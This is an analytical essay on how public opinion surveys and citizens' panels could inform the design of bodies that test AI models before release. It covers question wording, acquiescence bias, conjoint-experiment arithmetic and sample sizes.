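Sargent and colleagues argue that people may resist an oversight body they distrust even if its technical work is sound. Lundgren and Tallberg add that rules are more likely to be followed, and to last, if they match what people want. After reviewing surveys from around the world, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) argue in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that policymakers who ignore public opinion may fail to reach their own goals.

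The argument from acceptance is strong for evaluators because their main product is a report. If an evaluator clears a model and most people assume it was doing the company a favour, the report will reassure few people. If it later warns about a model, people may ignore the warning too.

The argument from compliance is weaker. Lundgren and Tallberg draw partly on research into why ordinary people obey the law, but an evaluator needs a few large companies to comply. Those companies are more likely to respond to penalties, customers and the terms of access than to a general feeling that the evaluator is legitimate.

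A survey can tell the designer only part of what determines whether an evaluator will survive politically. The American testing centre survived the firings of 2025 with help from Congress and technology companies, not because of a public campaign. Public support could matter more in future, since a politician who wanted to abolish a popular evaluator would have to explain why.

People who bear the risk from AI also have a claim to some say in who checks it, whatever the practical effects.

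### What the public can't judge

The main objection is that most people know too little about AI testing to choose a tester. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included questions on safety testing, though its researchers expected people with no background in computer science or AI to know little about it. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2024 poll in which 32% of Americans were confident they could explain how modern AI models work. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, only about 23% of people correctly answered all three factual questions about AI, one of which was to pick the AI company from Anthropic, a shipping line, a mining company and an insurer.

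Someone who has never heard of METR can't compare its staff with the government's, or say whether 20 business days is long enough for a test. But people don't need to understand accounting to object when a company chooses its own auditor, and they can follow an argument about access. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about a rule requiring companies to tell the government how they trained their models. Of those adults, 78% found it convincing that tests of a model's outputs alone would miss some problems, and 59% found it convincing that disclosure could lead to leaks. Both arguments are sound, and experts also make them.

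The objection is therefore right about competence and wrong about conflicts of interest, secrecy and power. This matches the difference between effectiveness and legitimacy. An evaluator is effective if it finds the dangers that exist, and legitimate if the people affected accept its right to do the job. It can have either quality without the other, and a trusted evaluator that misses dangers may do more harm than one that people ignore. Investors' trust in the rating agencies, for example, made the 2008 crisis worse.

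Brundage and colleagues warn that private audits without public oversight could turn into "compliance theater". Such audits might still poll well, because the public would see an outside firm and a certificate. Lawmakers should therefore use evidence of competence to draw up a shortlist of evaluators, then use public preference to choose among them.

### Which question people answered

People could endorse several testers, so Vigers and Lall's question is a good measure of which evaluators they would accept, but a poor measure of which one they would put first. The published totals don't show how many people wanted independent experts alone. It could be as many as 52%, or nobody, if everyone who chose experts also chose the government or the companies.

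When a survey lets people approve of more than one body, they tend to approve of several, so a lawmaker could use the results to defend almost any arrangement. Dreksler and colleagues cite an international survey from October 2022 in which 67% wanted governments and existing regulators to regulate AI, 67% wanted an independent AI regulator and 64% wanted industry to do it.

The layout of such questions matters too. Smyth and Dillman report that people endorse significantly more options when a survey asks for a yes or no on each one than when it asks them to tick everything that applies. Pew Research Center (2019) tested which layout is more accurate by randomly giving 4,581 US adults one or the other, with questions about whether they or a close relative had been through events such as losing a home to foreclosure. Its report, *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’*,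 concludes that the yes-or-no layout was more accurate. People might say yes to everything in that layout, but Smyth and colleagues (2006) found little sign of this in web surveys. If Gallup used a tick list, support for each tester could be higher than it reported.

RAND's survey allowed only one answer, which is better for finding a first choice, but it asked who should "manage and operate" AI. Sargent and colleagues chose this wording because they thought the public would find it easier than a question about the structure of governance. However, they present the answers as views on who should oversee AI, which is a different job from managing and operating it.

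Some survey questions combine things that a designer has to separate. The Program for Public Consultation found that 79% of respondents favoured compulsory tests before release for AI systems that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan. But in the question, either the government or a government-approved outside body would run the tests, so the result can't show which one people preferred. The question also concerned ordinary harms such as bias and lost privacy, so the result is weaker evidence of support for testing for biological weapons risks.

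### The pull towards agreement

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, a habit known as acquiescence bias. YouGov, which ran experiments on the bias, explains that critics expect it to be worst when people know little about a subject or have no firm opinion on it. Many people know little about AI evaluators or have no firm opinion on them.

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under control. Support was lower, between 59% and 78%, when people chose between two policies or said whether they supported a single proposal. The questions differed in subject as well as format, so the gap doesn't measure acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. But that bias is a reason to be more cautious about the agreement figures.

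Acquiescence can also create false differences between groups. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* reports 160 tests in which the bias sometimes badly distorted the relationship between two attitudes, and sometimes reversed it. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether they agreed that AI needs regulation, and whether they agreed that their country should work with others even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. The answers had a correlation of 0.23, higher than either had with any other attitude in the study. People who want regulation may really be more internationalist, or some people may just tend to agree with statements in general. The main experiment avoids this problem by making people choose between two proposals.

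Careless and dishonest respondents are a related problem for cheap online surveys. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traced one apparent finding about acquiescence to inattentive and fraudulent answers, and attention checks did not fully solve the problem. The Program for Public Consultation and the AI Policy Institute recruited people through online panels that anyone can join.

### Costs and sponsors

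Almost everyone will say they want safety if a survey asks about it without asking them to give anything up. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules. This was because people were comparing the ban with a better alternative, not because they had changed their minds about data centres.

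Answers depend just as much on which drawback a question mentions. Gallup asked about safety rules that would slow AI development, and most people still wanted the rules. Dupont and colleagues asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if this meant that countries like China took the lead. 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development. The questions differ in other ways, but the results suggest that many people will accept a delay and fewer will accept losing to China. The pollster Public First, in *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), found the same pattern a year later, with broad support for AI policies "in the abstract" and less enthusiasm for adopting specific ones now.

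Choosing which drawback a survey question should mention would be hard. A month of testing probably wouldn't give China the lead, but a rule that kept American models off the market for a year might. A fair question would state the delay that the proposal is likely to cause.

A survey's sponsor can influence the results by choosing which drawbacks and dangers to mention. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the option with safety standards mentioned preventing biological weapons and loss of control, while the option without them made users responsible for any illegal activity. Unsurprisingly, the standards won by 78% to 8%. The institute says it avoided slanted questions, and it published the full wording so readers can judge for themselves. It also had YouGov repeat some of the questions in 2023, with similar results, but the wording was identical, so this check could reveal problems with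 the sample but not with the questions.

The 2024 poll that mentioned China has a foreword by the director of the Center for Data Innovation. The Program for Public Consultation took some of its arguments against compulsory testing from the center's submissions. Neither sponsor's views make its numbers false, but a lawmaker can rely more on an answer that two sponsors with opposite views both get.

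The Program for Public Consultation presented the drawbacks better. Before asking people whether they supported compulsory tests, it gave them a briefing and five arguments on each side. At least 77% found each argument in favour convincing, and at least 59% found each argument against convincing. At least 43% must have found both arguments in the first pair convincing. After weighing both sides, 79% still supported the tests. The most persuasive argument against them, convincing to 69%, was that federal officials could insert political bias. Support for compulsory testing therefore seems fairly robust, but many supporters would have reason to want the tester protected from politicians.

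### What a 12-point gap means

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment avoids several of these problems, but its results are easy to misread. Respondents had to choose one proposal from each pair, so the marginal means for the two purposes average 50%. The 12-point gap between safety and innovation therefore means that respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, but not that 56% of people prefer safety.

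Suppose the survey sets the purpose of each proposal at random, independently of the other proposal. In half of the pairs, both proposals will have the same purpose, so purpose can't decide the winner. Proposals in those pairs win 50% of the time on average. The marginal mean of 56% mixes these pairs with the ones that differ, where safety proposals win a larger share, *w*:

56% = (½ × 50%) + (½ × *w*), so *w* = 62%

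By the same arithmetic, a 3-point gap means that the favoured option wins about 53% of the pairs that differ.

The study's appendix shows that the assumption of independence was slightly wrong, because the survey platform never paired two identical proposals. Three features with two options each make eight possible proposals, so each could face seven others, of which three have the same purpose and four have the other one. Purpose therefore matched in about 43% of pairs, not 50%. With this correction and the exact gap of 12.5 points, proposals aimed at safety won about 61% of the pairs that differed in purpose. Proposals with government authority, where the gap was 2.9 points, won about 52.5% of the pairs that differed in authority.

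The same correction gives these figures for each country:

| Country | Safety against innovation: share won by safety | Government against technology firms: share won by government |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69% | 55% |
| Germany | 68% | 55% |
| United States | 65% | 52% |
| South Africa | 62% | 47% |
| Brazil | 58% | 48% |
| India | 53% | 51% |
| China | 51% | 59% |

The safety results for India and China both fall just short of statistical significance in the weighted analysis.

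People also chose whichever proposal the survey listed first 55.8% of the time. A proposal's position on the screen had about twice as much influence as whether a government or technology firms would develop the rules. Each option appeared equally often in both positions, so the order doesn't bias the results, but its influence suggests that many people had no firm view on whether governments or firms should develop the rules. Sargent and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their survey.

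Even the corrected figures show how often people choose an option, which can differ from how many people prefer it. Suppose 60% of people lean slightly towards firms and choose the government in 48% of the pairs that differ on the evaluator, while the other 40% choose it in 60% of them. The government wins about 53% of these pairs overall, although most people lean towards firms. A lawmaker who wants to know what the majority prefers should also ask people directly.

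### A better survey

No survey in the previous section varied the features that a designer of an evaluator has to choose. A conjoint experiment could do this. It would begin by telling people exactly which job they are considering, which is to test whether a new AI model is dangerous before its release. Each person would then compare pairs of arrangements with these features:

| Feature | Options |
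|---|---|
| Who tests the model | The company's own staff; a government laboratory; an outside organisation |
| Who pays the tester | The company; a fund that all AI companies pay into; taxpayers |
| What the tester can see | Only the model's answers; also its inner workings and the company's records |
| What the public can read | Nothing; a summary; the full report without dangerous details |
| Who can block the release | Only the company; a government body |
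| How long testing delays the release | Two weeks; three months |

The wording avoids "independent experts" because both words imply approval. Using "an outside organisation" instead lets the survey test whether people still like an outside tester when the company pays it. This is the main question in the dispute over auditors, and it can't be answered from Gallup's 72%.

Including the delay in the survey shows how much longer people would wait to get each of the other features. Suppose that going from two weeks to three months makes people 4 percentage points less likely to choose an arrangement, while an outside tester makes them 8 percentage points more likely. People would then, on average, accept the longer delay to get the outside tester. The survey should use delays from real tests, so that it neither understates nor exaggerates the wait.

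A company always pays its own staff and decides what they can see, so the survey should vary payment and access only for the other two testers. Six features may be too many. Lundgren and Tallberg used three to keep the comparison manageable, so a trial run should check whether people read all six. If they don't, access is the best feature to drop, because it depends most on technical knowledge.

The survey should also include some of their precautions, such as neutral descriptions of similar length and an introduction that covers both benefits and risks. Asking some people the same questions again a month later would show how firm their opinions are.

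### How many people it needs

The number of people depends on the smallest difference the survey has to detect. Suppose that is 3 points, and the designers want an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of proposals they need for each option is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,360

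The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no choice when about half of people choose yes.

Comparing three kinds of tester takes about 13,080 proposals, or about 1,100 people if each person sees six pairs (12 proposals). Measuring the effect of who pays takes about 1,600 people, because a third of the proposals involve the company's own staff and don't vary who pays.

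These numbers are too low for a real survey. Answers from one person resemble each other, so 12 answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from 12 people. Pollsters also give extra weight to groups with too few people in the sample, which makes the results less precise. In the American results of Lundgren and Tallberg's study, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) on the government question was 0.76 points, compared with about 0.53 if the answers had been independent and unweighted. The required sample grows with the square of the ratio between these two errors, so the American survey would need about 2,300 people instead of 1,100.

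In Britain the same calculation gives about 9,400. Only 3% of the British sample had a low level of education, so the pollster had to count some people more than 16 times. Recruiting more people from that group at the start would be much cheaper than interviewing thousands of extra graduates.

Testing how features of an evaluator work in combination requires more respondents. Even before these adjustments, a survey would need about 6,500 people to detect whether company payment reduces the appeal of an outside tester by 3 points more than it reduces the appeal of a government laboratory. Detecting a 6-point difference would take a quarter as many. The 6-point target is more sensible, because a lawmaker shouldn't redesign an evaluator over a 3-point difference in a survey.

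### What the results could decide

Even a perfect version of this survey would measure only what people prefer. Each design choice also depends on facts that have to come from elsewhere:

| Design choice | What the survey could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Which testers people would accept | Which testers find the most dangers; one way to learn this is to give them the same model with known faults |
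| Who pays | Whether company payment costs a tester its credibility | Whether payment changes the findings, which takes a field experiment like the one in Gujarat |
| Access | Whether people discount a report from a tester who saw little | How much access a particular test requires |
| Publication | How much secrecy people tolerate | Which details would help an attacker |
| Power to block | Whether people want a public body to have it, and what delay they would accept | Whether the power is lawful, and whether officials would use it well |

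When public preference conflicts with the other evidence, the designer can sometimes accommodate both. For example, if a government laboratory turned out to be the best tester for biological weapons but people preferred an outside organisation, one could review the laboratory's findings and publish its own opinion. But if the public preferred a tester that kept missing planted faults, the designer should overrule the public and explain why.

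### Citizens' panels

Survey respondents have a few minutes each, while a citizens' panel gives a smaller group several days to consider an issue. The organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lottery, adjust the selection so that the group resembles the country, and pay them to attend. Members hear from witnesses on different sides, question them, discuss the issue in small groups and write recommendations.

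A panel suits questions that are too complicated for a survey but don't require technical skill. It could decide, for example, whether an evaluator should step aside if a colleague is married to someone at the company, or whether the public should trust a report after the company has removed most of the evidence. Members could question METR, its critics, an AI company and a government tester before deciding. The panel's reasons would also be useful, since a lawmaker can respond to a reason more easily than to a survey percentage.

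Panels have weaknesses too. The organisers choose the witnesses and the briefing papers, so they can influence the result as much as a pollster can, and confident members may dominate the discussion. A panel of 100 is also too small to measure national opinion, because even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 points. After several days of study, its members no longer resemble the public, most of whom will never hear the evidence. Their recommendations show what people might think if they knew more, so an evaluator based on them may still be unpopular.

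A designer could hold one panel before the survey and another after it. The first panel would find out which arrangements people understand and which words mislead them. The survey would then measure preferences across the country, and the second panel could consider the hardest trade-offs in the results. Supporters and opponents of stronger regulation should choose the witnesses together, and the organisers should publish all briefing papers and record panel members' opinions before and after the discussion.
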